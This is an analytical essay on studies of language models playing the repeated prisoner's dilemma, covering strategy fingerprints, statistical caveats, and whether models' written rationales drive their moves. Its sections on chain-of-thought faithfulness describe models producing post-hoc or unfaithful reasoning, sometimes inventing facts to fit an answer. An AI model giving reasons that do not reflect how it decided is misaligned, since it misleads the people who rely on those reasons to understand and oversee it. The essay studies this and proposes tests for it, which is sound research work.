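Suppose Gemini starts defecting and doesn't stop. Grim trigger responds by defecting for the rest of the match, so Gemini earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Win-stay lose-shift also switches to defection, but it treats mutual defection as a loss, so it returns to cooperation in the next round and Gemini exploits it again. Gemini's points then alternate between 1 and 5, averaging 3, the same as if it had kept cooperating.

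Trying to restore cooperation too early can even be a mistake. If Gemini cooperates in the round right after its defection, win-stay lose-shift defects and earns 5 points, which counts as a win, so it defects again. To return to mutual cooperation, Gemini must defect once more before cooperating. Claude cooperates 65% of the time after DC, so win-stay lose-shift would often exploit it. Against a provoked grim trigger, a player with Claude's fingerprint would keep cooperating in about half of the remaining rounds and earn 0.49 points a round, compared with 0.86 for a player with Gemini's. Claude met neither of these opponents in the all-model contest.

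The average scores in the table also depend on how long the matches happened to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros use this to explain why basic Gemini, oddly, outscored advanced Gemini against grim trigger while cooperating less. Two opponents are also a narrow basis for a general verdict. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments because the usual results rest on a few rather arbitrarily chosen opponents. They found no single strategy that does well across different environments.

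The matches against grim trigger also provide a check on the fingerprint. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have made the first defection in any match where cooperation broke down. If advanced Gemini had opened with cooperation and then cooperated after CC with probability 0.992, it should have defected first in only one or two of 20 matches and cooperated in at least 93% of its moves on average, but it cooperated in 70%.

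A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 matches. Either Gemini sometimes opened with a defection, which the fingerprint leaves out, or it broke off cooperation with grim trigger more often than with other opponents, which an average over all opponents hides. In both cases Gemini defected first more often than its fingerprint suggests. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that the Gemini models were "simply more willing to experiment with defection". These matches are much better evidence for that than the 0.992, which OpenAI's model also had in the ordinary tournament.

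### Style mixed with circumstances

Averaging over opponents causes problems for strategies other than grim trigger too. A model that has just suffered its first defection after a long friendly run is in a different position from one that has suffered five in a row, but both decisions are grouped under "after CD". A model might forgive a first defection 60% of the time and any later one 5% of the time. If first defections make up a fifth of the cases, its measured forgiveness is 0.16. If they make up three quarters, it is 0.46. These are almost exactly OpenAI's values in the ordinary tournament and the all-model contest, respectively, even though the hypothetical model follows the same rule in both cases.

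It is unknown whether OpenAI's model behaved this way, but the explanation is plausible. In the ordinary tournament, many defections came from players such as Random and Alternator, which defect repeatedly. In the all-model contest, most opponents were language models that nearly always cooperated, so a larger share of defections were probably isolated.

The Bayesian player, whose rule is known, shows the same effect. After DC, its rule is to keep defecting against an opponent it takes for always cooperate and to return to cooperation with one it takes for tit-for-tat. Its overall probability of cooperating after DC in the all-model contest was 0.480, which looks like random choice but is probably an average of these two reactions.

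A summary based on one round can't separate strategies that differ only in how they respond to earlier rounds. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies strategies that react to the opponent's behaviour over the last several rounds, and a language model that can read 20 past moves may well be using one. Gradual, whose punishments grow with the number of defections so far, would look like an inconsistent memory-one player if it were reduced to four cooperation rates, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

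Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) report in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* that earlier attempts to infer human strategies from moves in the repeated game reached very different conclusions. They attribute this to short experiments and different assumptions about which strategies people might be using. Their method first groups players who act alike, then estimates a memory-one strategy for each group, which avoids averaging very different people into a strategy that none of them used. For a language model, the corresponding step would be to calculate a separate fingerprint for each kind of opponent.

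Experimenters can also control the opponents. *Nicer than Humans*, by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents with set levels of hostility, so every model faced the same mixture of cooperation and defection whatever it played. In the 2025 tournaments, by contrast, a model's moves influenced its opponents' behavior and therefore which situations it faced.

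### How many decisions lie behind each number

Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report how many decisions each probability is based on, and they give no confidence intervals (the ranges within which the true values plausibly lie). They say they archived the move records publicly, so anyone could count the decisions exactly, but the totals in the paper are enough for a rough estimate.

OpenAI's model accounted for 20 of the 68 language-model copies over the five phases of the all-model contest, so it made about 3,600 of the 12,355 moves. It defected in 4.3% of its moves, or about 155 times. About 140 of those defections would have been followed by another round, in which the model was deciding after DC or DD. It defected again between 68% and 84% of the time, which accounts for 95 to 117 of its defections. Another dozen or so broke off mutual cooperation, leaving roughly 25 to 50 in reply to exploitation.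 Since the model retaliated 53% of the time when exploited, opponents must have exploited it only about 50 to 90 times.

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around OpenAI's forgiveness rate of 47% extends at least 10 percentage points in each direction. By the same reasoning, Claude had between 90 and 190 cases, so the margin around its 63% is 7 to 10 points. The 15-point gap between them is about as large as chance alone could produce. Decisions within a match also depend on each other, so the true margins are probably wider. The evidence that Claude was more forgiving than Gemini is much stronger, because that gap is over 50 points. Claude's lead over OpenAI is also more convincing after DC, where Claude cooperated twice as often.

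Gemini's forgiveness rate in the ordinary tournament is based on even less data. By the same estimate, opponents exploited Gemini at most about 90 times there, so the reported 3.4% represents two or three cooperative moves. The reported tripling under mutation represents an increase to perhaps ten. Because Gemini's output is partly random, a handful of different replies could have removed much of that change.

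Claude played in only one tournament, so its style can't be compared across tournaments. The evidence that it is forgiving comes from one small model that played mostly against other language models and copies of itself. OpenAI's model was three times as forgiving against opponents like these as it was against the classic strategies, so Claude's forgiveness may partly reflect its opponents.

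## What the models' written reasons show

Before every move, each model had to write a short rationale, and the seven tournaments produced 31,949 of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros also claim that the models reason their way to their moves and that each company's models do so differently. The rationales are the main evidence for this, because a fingerprint records only what a model did.

### How two language models coded the rationales

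Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random 10% sample, 3,194 rationales, and had two language models, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Gemini Flash, code each one. The models coded references to the time horizon, meaning the rounds remaining or the chance of the match ending, as explicit (for example, citing the 25% chance of stopping), implicit ("in the long run") or none. They also coded "opponent modelling", whether the rationale offered a hypothesis about the opponent, as yes or no. Claude 3 Haiku had also played in the all-model contest, so it coded some of its own text. The paper's list of shared files mentions a hand-coded sample of more than 5,000 rationales, which matches neither the sample size nor the coding method described in the text.

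Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The methods text gives a single kappa of 0.79. The appendix gives 0.75 for the time horizon and 0.60 for opponent modelling, so the coders agreed less well than the methods text suggests.

The figure of 0.60 measures how far the coders' agreement exceeded chance, as a share of the maximum possible. Gemini answered yes for 73.0% of the rationales and Claude for 85.5%. Two coders answering at random at those rates would agree 66.3% of the time. Gemini and Claude agreed 86.6% of the time, which is 20.3 percentage points above chance out of a possible 33.7, or 0.60.

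The two coders disagreed mostly because they defined opponent modelling differently. Gemini required an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", while Claude also accepted any decision that depended on the opponent's moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will cooperate". Claude answered yes 12.5 percentage points more often than Gemini, and the two disagreed on only 13.4% of the rationales, so Claude must have been the one answering yes in about 97% of the disagreements. Most of the paper's results use only the labels on which both coders agreed, so they leave out many rationales that simply react to the opponent's last move.

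### Time and the opponent

These are the overall results for the two companies that played in every tournament:

| | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mention of the time horizon | 52.9% | 30.7% |
| Implicit mention of the time horizon | 42.0% | 45.7% |
| Opponent modelling | 76.6% | 75.3% |

Gemini's rationales mentioned time more often and more precisely, while the two companies' models wrote about their opponents equally often. The first two rows add up to 94.9% for Gemini and 76.4% for OpenAI. Another table in the paper counts horizon mentions by tournament, and those counts total only 1,175 of 1,678 rationales for Gemini (70%) and 558 of 970 for OpenAI (58%). Payne and Alloui-Cros do not explain the difference, but the tables may cover different tournaments. Gemini leads by about 19 points in the first table and 12 in the second.

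Claude mentioned the time horizon in all of its coded rationales and cooperated in 96% of its moves, so a model can mention the time horizon often without playing harshly.

In the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 coded rationales and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that OpenAI's model thought about the future less as matches became shorter. Ten rationales are too few to support this, because 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The model's rates in the longer matches, 58% at a 10% chance of stopping and 43% at 25%, both fall within that range.

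They also point out that Gemini modelled its opponent in only 44 of 147 rationales in the tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last. They see this as strategic, since an opponent's character matters less when few further rounds are likely. A simpler explanation is that about three quarters of the decisions in that tournament were opening moves, made before the opponent had done anything to interpret.

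### Do the reasons go with the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros consider whether the rationales are "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for by-products that serve no purpose of their own. They reject this idea, arguing that for a language model writing is thinking, and that the model reaches its decision by writing the rationale.

The model writes its rationale before its move, so the rationale could affect the move. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When the model writes C or D, that text includes its rationale. But it also includes the payoffs, the stopping probability and the match history, and the model could be choosing the move from these alone.

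Their next argument is that the content of the rationales correlates with the moves. This table shows how often the models cooperated when they did and did not mention the time horizon, with the number of rationales in brackets:

| Chance of stopping | Gemini, mentioned | Gemini, not mentioned | OpenAI, mentioned | OpenAI, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% (696) | 85% (381) | 93% (380) | 87% (272) |
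| 10% with mutation | 93% (213) | 14% (22) | 89% (120) | 73% (59) |
| 25% | 63% (120) | 82% (98) | 82% (55) | 78% (74) |
| 75% | 1% (146) | 0% (2) | 100% (3) | 100% (7) |

The correlation between mentioning time and cooperating is not stable. For Gemini at 10%, mentioning time was associated with a 2-point difference in cooperation in the ordinary tournaments and an 80-point difference with mutation. At 25%, it was associated with less cooperation.

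A correlation like this can also arise if something else influences both the rationale and the move. If an opponent has defected eight times in a row, for example, the model is likely to write about those defections instead of the long run, and it is also likely to defect. Mentions of time would then correlate with cooperation even if they had no effect on the move. This may be what happened in the mutation tournament, where 22 of Gemini's rationales didn't mention time and 19 of those ended in defection.

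The model's version is another possible common cause. A 10% sample of the advanced tournament at 25% would contain about 173 rationales, but the table lists 347, so that row must combine the older and newer models. The older Gemini cooperated much less than the newer one at 25%. If the two versions also differed in how often they mentioned time, combining them could create a correlation that neither version shows on its own, or hide one that both show.

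The evidence on opponent modelling has a similar problem. Both companies' models cooperated less when they modelled the opponent. When each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, for example, OpenAI's model cooperated in 86% of the rationales with modelling and in all 27 without it. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that thinking about the opponent draws a model's attention to the danger of exploitation. But opening moves make up about a tenth of all decisions at that setting, and rationales without modelling made up between 7% and 12% of each model's total in the two tournaments that used it. If these are largely the same decisions, the models cooperated more without modelling because no opponent had defected against them yet.

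The most striking result is that OpenAI's model retaliated against a defection 76.2% of the time when its rationale modelled the opponent and never when it didn't. The second group contains about 23 rationales, 15.4% of the 149 that followed a defection. That is enough to show a real difference, but the coding may have produced it. A rationale that explains retaliation will nearly always mention the defection, and Claude, one of the two coders, counted any such reaction as modelling. If both coders had to agree that a rationale didn't model the opponent, as in the paper's other tables, hardly any retaliation could have been coded that way. Gemini retaliated in 84.9% of cases even without modelling, perhaps because its rationales could justify defection by the payoffs or the short horizon instead.

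Payne and Alloui-Cros add that Gemini modelled its opponents less often after a defection, and they think mere justifications would not change in this way. Gemini's rate fell from 78.5% to 70.2%, while OpenAI's fell from 87.1% to 84.6%. But a justification written after the decision would also vary with the history, because the model can see the history either way.

Some of the published rationales show that a model's stated reason can have little connection to its move. Playing against Random, Claude twice considered the same 10% chance of the match ending. In one rationale it called the chance high, dismissed long-term cooperation and defected. In the other it cooperated in the hope of a longer relationship. In the tournament with a 75% chance of the match ending, OpenAI's model cited that chance and then cooperated to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros fairly call that last step almost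 a non sequitur, so the example is poor evidence that the stated reasons determined the move.

### Two revealing mistakes

The paper's best evidence that a model's written reasons affect its moves comes from the model's mistakes. If a model states something false and then makes the move that would be right if the statement were true, the statement may have caused the move.

In the 75% tournament, Gemini once gave the expected length of the match as 4 rounds. The correct figure is 1.33, and 4 would be right only if the chance of stopping were 25%. Gemini then wrote that cooperation is worthwhile over several rounds, and cooperated. Of its 146 coded rationales that mentioned time in this tournament, this was the only one to end in cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros think it would probably have defected without the error.

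That is a reasonable inference, since a rare move followed an error that would justify it. The error also comes in the first sentence, before any argument for cooperating. But we would need to know how often Gemini made the same error in the other 145 rationales and defected anyway. If it did so often, the error can't have had much influence. Gemini may instead have already been likely to cooperate, and produced a number to support that choice.

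The other example is weaker. OpenAI's model was playing Random in a tournament with a 25% chance of stopping, and Random had defected in the fourth round. The model cooperated again, writing that both players had cooperated throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that if it had chosen its move from the real history and made up the reasons later, it would more likely have defected. That is true, but at 25% the newer OpenAI model cooperated 16% to 19% of the time after an opponent's defection, so this move could have happened without a misreading.

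They describe such misreadings as very rare, but the two coders had no instructions to compare the rationales with the match records. In at least one other published rationale, Claude made a similar error, writing that Random had cooperated in two of six rounds and then that it had cooperated in three of the last four. A program could check such statements across the whole archive and count how often the model's move fits the false history instead of the real one.

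### Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river lies south of a place and whether the place lies south of the river, so the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other. Fifteen models answered every question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. The team counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was far more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors followed a general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question.

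GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model in the advanced tournaments, had the highest rate, 13.49%. The rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the temperature. Their main setting was 0.7, the same as in the tournaments. They also give an example from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tournaments' other advanced model. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" has no meaning between continents.

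In other cases, models changed the facts to fit the answer, giving the same film different release dates for the two questions. Gemini may have invented its 4 rounds in the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that they have not settled whether the answer shapes the facts or the facts shape the answer, because rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine its answer.

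In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied the internal activity of five small open models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, as they answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the wrong answer, some models wrote false premises to support it, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

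The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, the answer changed more often, and on one task it changed in more than half of cases for every model. So a model may follow written reasoning when it is present but still reach the same answer without it. It is unknown whether the choice between C and D is more like an easy factual question or a logical deduction, and this may differ between models. An OpenAI model that cooperates in nearly every first round, for example, needs little reasoning to make that choice.

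Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separates reaching a stated conclusion by reasoning from acting on that conclusion, which the tournament paper treats as one step. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play Texas Hold'em poker. The models almost always made the move they had announced, with mismatches in 0.7% to 1.8% of decisions, but the announced move often did not follow from their reasoning. In one case, Claude estimated its chance of winning at 42% and stated a rule that it should raise above about 22%, but then called instead because it considered the hand marginal. Such mistakes made up a third of Claude's errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5% of them were on the cautious side.

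Claude's caution resembles a style because it persisted despite the rule the model had just written down. OpenAI's model did something similar when it cited the 75% chance of stopping and cooperated anyway. Wang cut Claude's mistakes of this kind from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions by telling it to apply the rule mechanically.

The closest experiment to the tournaments is more favourable to Payne and Alloui-Cros. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. They cut off its reasoning after every sentence and measured which move it would choose at that point and which strategy it thought it was facing. This table compares the results before any reasoning with those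 after all of it:

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model's choice of move clearly changed while it was reasoning, and it typically settled only 98% of the way through. The model's view of its opponent tended to change before its choice did. In one game against a player that always cooperates, the model became sure of its opponent's strategy about halfway through its reasoning and switched to defection about five sentences later. Reasoning could also make its play worse. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ended up misidentifying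 its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning.

But the model often played well without knowing whom it faced. It rarely identified Random, yet it strongly favoured defection, the best move against that opponent. In one tournament rationale, Gemini worked out that its opponent was alternating between C and D, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call "a terrific illustration of reasoning in action". But Gemini did not need to know this either, because it concluded that defecting was better whatever the opponent did, and it had already defected in the previous five rounds.

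The written reasoning was also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues translated a model's internal activity into the words it was disposed to produce. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in this translation but not in the written reasoning, and in 74%, words about exploitation did. Their model was trained to reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a short paragraph.

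Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games that included repeated games with two actions. Simple statistical models trained on the language models' internal activity estimated the opponent's strategy more accurately than the language models did when asked. The language models also used this internal information poorly, since acting optimally on it would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. A model's written reasons may therefore describe the opponent differently from the information that influenced its move, and neither may fully determine the move.

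### Changing the rationale to see if the move changes

None of these experiments tested the tournament rationales, but researchers could do so with the archived matches, starting with Gemini's 4-round error. They would give Gemini the same prompt and have it continue from either the original rationale or a copy with "4 rounds" corrected to "1.33 rounds", running each version many times because its output is partly random. If Gemini nearly always defected with the corrected number but mostly cooperated with the original, the number would have influenced its choice. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses this design for language-model agents in general, replacing one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one and having the agent redo everything after it.

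The opposite change, inserting the 4-round error into rationales that ended in defection, would be just as useful because it would show whether the error can produce cooperation. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes both kinds of change, correcting intermediate results that a model got wrong and altering others, on tasks where a fixed rule determines what the new answer should be. The prisoner's dilemma has no such rule unless the opponent's strategy is known, so matches against grim trigger or Alternator would be the best place to start.

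A test also needs a control, because any edit to the text might change the model's move. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes a placebo, an edit that keeps the meaning and should leave the answer unchanged. For Gemini's rationale, the placebo could be writing the number of rounds as a word, "four rounds".

Editing alone can't settle the matter. Cox and colleagues showed, by substituting arguments, that a model may follow an altered rationale even if it would have reached its original answer without one. Researchers would therefore also have to ask for the letter only, or cut the rationale short at different points, as in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. If the fingerprints stayed the same without rationales, the styles would not depend on the written reasoning. Later experiments give some reason to expect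 this, since they found distinct styles in models told to give no explanation.

Researchers could test the styles most directly by giving OpenAI's model a rationale that Gemini wrote in the same situation, with the conclusion removed, and giving Gemini one from OpenAI's model. If OpenAI's model then played like Gemini, the two would differ mainly in what they write. If it still cooperated, they would differ in how they turn an argument into a move, or in a preference that the argument doesn't affect.

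### Reasoning or memorisation

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue from the results that the models reason rather than repeat what they memorised in training. Whether the rationales are faithful is a separate question, because a model could recite a textbook argument and act on it, or work out its move afresh and explain it badly.

They argue partly that no model could have memorised the right sequence of moves, because matches end at random, some opponents act at random, and the training data could hardly have contained matches between these particular language models. But a model could have memorised a rule such as tit-for-tat, which works against unfamiliar opponents, ignores the stopping probability and can be played by a program of a few lines. In its mistaken 4-round rationale, Gemini names tit-for-tat and describes it as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", the standard terms in the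 literature on Axelrod's tournaments. Its reasoning there combines this remembered advice with an incorrect calculation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's other main argument is that the companies' models played differently even though they had presumably all been trained on the same literature on the prisoner's dilemma, so they can't simply have been repeating it. But other differences in training would also produce different styles. Each company selects its own data and then trains its models further on how to behave, which might give one model a strong habit of cooperating and make another quicker to defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros allow for this, since they chose models from different companies partly to see whether differences in training lead to different fingerprints. A distinctive fingerprint also doesn't require reasoning, since fixed rules such as grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift have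 very distinctive ones.

Gemini's near-total switch to defection at a 75% chance of stopping is better evidence of calculation, because a fixed habit would not produce it. However, a slightly longer memorised rule, to cooperate in a long game and defect in a one-off game, would also produce the switch. To distinguish this rule from calculation, researchers need a case where the two lead to different moves.

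Changing one payoff would create such a case. A match with a 25% chance of ending after each round lasts four rounds on average. Under the usual payoffs, always cooperating against grim trigger earns an average of 12 points, and always defecting earns 8. If mutual defection paid 2.8 points instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but always defecting would earn 13.4 points, more than the 12 from cooperating. A model that had only memorised the advice to cooperate in repeated games would still cooperate, while one that worked out the payoffs against grim trigger would defect.

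## Asking models for a full strategy, and changing the wording

The 2025 fingerprints reflect both each model's strategy and the opponents it met. To avoid this, Pal and colleagues described a single situation to a model, asked for its next move, and repeated the question 50 times. They did this for the opening move and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which takes 250 answers and gives a complete memory-one strategy.

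They questioned Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 with a prompt that avoided the vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma. It described an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds in which each side chooses L or R, and it listed the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, with L as the cooperative option. It also stated that the model's final reward was its total points, gave both players' moves and points from the previous round, and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

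This method collects 50 answers for each situation, however rarely it would come up in a match. The mix of opponents can't affect the result, because there are no opponents. Once researchers have the five probabilities, they can calculate how the strategy would do against any other strategy, including ones the model has never played against.

The method's drawbacks are that the model sees only one round of history and has to react to moves it didn't choose. GPT-4o, for example, had to say what it would do after exploiting a cooperator, even though its answers implied it would never defect first. Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other in ten-round games, but the models defected too rarely for these games to confirm how they respond to defection.

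The researchers chose settings that make the models' output as predictable as possible, so 50 identical answers show only that a model answers this exact prompt consistently. It might give a different answer if the prompt changed slightly.

### Five baseline strategies

The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
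|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

As in the 2025 tournaments, the models all kept up mutual cooperation but differed in how they responded to a defection. GPT-4o was the harshest, whereas in 2025 Gemini had been harsher than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

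The strategy names in the last column are approximate. After mutual defection, win-stay lose-shift always cooperates and grim trigger never does, while Gemini cooperated 42% of the time. Pal and colleagues call Gemini's strategy a variant of win-stay lose-shift, but they describe nearly identical numbers from another of their experiments as close to grim trigger.

### Two meanings of "forgiving"

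Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated right after an opponent exploited it, but always cooperated after mutual defection. Claude 3 Haiku had often cooperated in both situations in 2025. Both models are "forgiving" in some sense, but they would behave very differently in a match.

Suppose two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 are cooperating and one defects by accident. Like two tit-for-tat players, they then take turns exploiting each other until the match ends. Applying the earlier calculation of recovery times to the new strategies gives this:

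| Model | Expected rounds for two copies to restore cooperation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Never |

Two copies of Claude 3 Haiku needed 2.8 rounds. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4 is less forgiving than Gemini. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 never stop retaliating against each other, but each still earns 2.5 points a round, compared with 1 point for each of two copies of GPT-4o. Against an opponent that always defects, however, Claude Sonnet 4 is very lenient and cooperates every other round.

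Pal and colleagues also asked the same questions with two rounds of history instead of one, and some answers reversed. Claude always cooperated after exploiting the other player when the prompt described only the last round, but never when the prompt also said that both had cooperated in the round before. If two copies followed these strategies based on two rounds after an accidental defection, they would both defect every other round and average 1.75 points.

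Llama, like the hypothetical model described earlier, usually forgave isolated defections and punished repeated ones. After an opponent exploited it, Llama cooperated in 38 of 50 cases if both had cooperated in the round before, and in none if the opponent had exploited it in that round too.

### Claude's wins in the calculated tournaments

Pal and colleagues calculated the results of round-robin tournaments between the strategies, without further play by the models, under 15 conditions: the baseline, a version with the added sentence "Play like a pro", four stated stopping probabilities and nine sets of payoffs. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments when strategies also played copies of themselves, and 11 when they didn't. Pal and colleagues conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

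The winning margins could be tiny. A player that cooperates with all five opponents throughout, including its own copy, averages 3 points a round from each, for a total of 15. GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 to 14.9792 at baseline, but Claude beat GPT-5 by 14.9705 to 14.9697 with "Play like a pro".

The scores are close because Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama all open with cooperation at baseline and never defect first, so they earn exactly 3 points a round from each other. Their ranking therefore depends entirely on how each responds when Gemini opens with a defection, which it does 18% of the time. GPT-4o, whose grim trigger strategy never returns to cooperation after a defection, came fourth, and Gemini came last.

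Forgiver would do much worse in a field with a constant defector, which would alternate between earning 5 points and 1 point against it, while Forgiver alternated between 0 and 1. In an endless match, the defector would average 3 points a round, no more than it would get by cooperating. If the match can end after any round, defecting earns slightly more, because the 5 comes first. Claude's strategy is therefore not a Nash equilibrium if there is any chance of the match ending. With a 1% chance after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's baseline strategies are still Nash equilibria.

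### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues then added one sentence at a time to the baseline prompt and asked all the questions again. Four of the sentences were competitive, four were cooperative and "Play like a pro" was neutral. This table gives the closest known strategy for each combination, with "≈" marking approximate matches.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
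|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
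| "Think about winning" | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro" | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | ≈ Grim trigger | ≈ Grim trigger | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | ≈ Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
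| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | ≈ Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver |

Much of this is obedience. When a model defects after being told to exploit the other agent, its own style has little to do with it. The differences between models given the same sentence are more informative. With "Think about fair outcomes", Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 cases right after an opponent exploited it, while Claude never did. At baseline, Llama had forgiven an exploitation 13 times out of 50, more than any other model. All nine sentences reduced that number to 4 or fewer, and even "Be a saint" reduced it to zero.

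The effect of "Maximize your own number of points" is harder to explain as obedience, because the baseline prompt already defined the model's reward as its total points, so the sentence added almost no information about the game. Yet Claude went from always cooperating in the first round to defecting in all 250 of its answers. Gemini and GPT-4o also always defected in the first round, and they cooperated only sometimes after mutual cooperation.

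This sentence was also bad advice for these models. In its calculated tournament, where matches last 100 rounds on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each totalled 6.78 points a round over their five opponents, whereas Claude had earned 14.98 without the sentence. Llama won with 8.97 points by playing grim trigger, which cooperates fully with GPT-5 and with its own copy and loses only one round to each defector.

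The instruction "Play like a pro" sets no goal, but it changed Llama's strategy from a generous one to grim trigger. With the same instruction, Claude cooperated after exploiting an opponent in 5 cases, down from 50. Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 changed much less.

### Why the 2025 models kept cooperating

Payne and Alloui-Cros's prompt also told the models to maximise their total score, but the models didn't always defect. In the all-model contest, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini defected so rarely that they must have cooperated on most first moves. Opponents haven't acted before the first move, so live opponents and longer histories can't fully explain the difference from Pal and colleagues' result.

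Pal and colleagues tested larger and mostly newer models, which may react more strongly to a stated goal. They also gave every model a standing instruction, "Follow specified goals", which could have made the models give more weight to any goal in the added sentence. The words "your own" may matter too, since they contrast the model's points with the other player's, whereas a total score only suggests adding up the whole match.

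The answer letters are another possible explanation. The 2025 models answered with C or D, which makes it easy to recognise the prisoner's dilemma and recall the textbook advice to cooperate. A model that sees only L and R has to recognise the game from its payoffs before that advice can influence it. But four of the five models always cooperated in the first round under neutral labels when nothing else was added, so the labels alone don't cause defection.

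The 2025 models also had to write down their reasoning before moving, which might have protected them from a hasty reading of "maximise". Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues ran at a high reasoning setting, kept cooperating after the sentence about maximising points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, switched to defection. Llama 3.3 is not a reasoning model, and it kept its opening cooperation.

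The most likely cause seems to be the standing instruction combined with the emphasis on the model's own points, because the added sentence told the models little they didn't already know. Researchers could easily test this by starting from the 2025 prompt and changing the labels, the standing instruction, the goal and the request for reasons one at a time.

### Changing the payoffs

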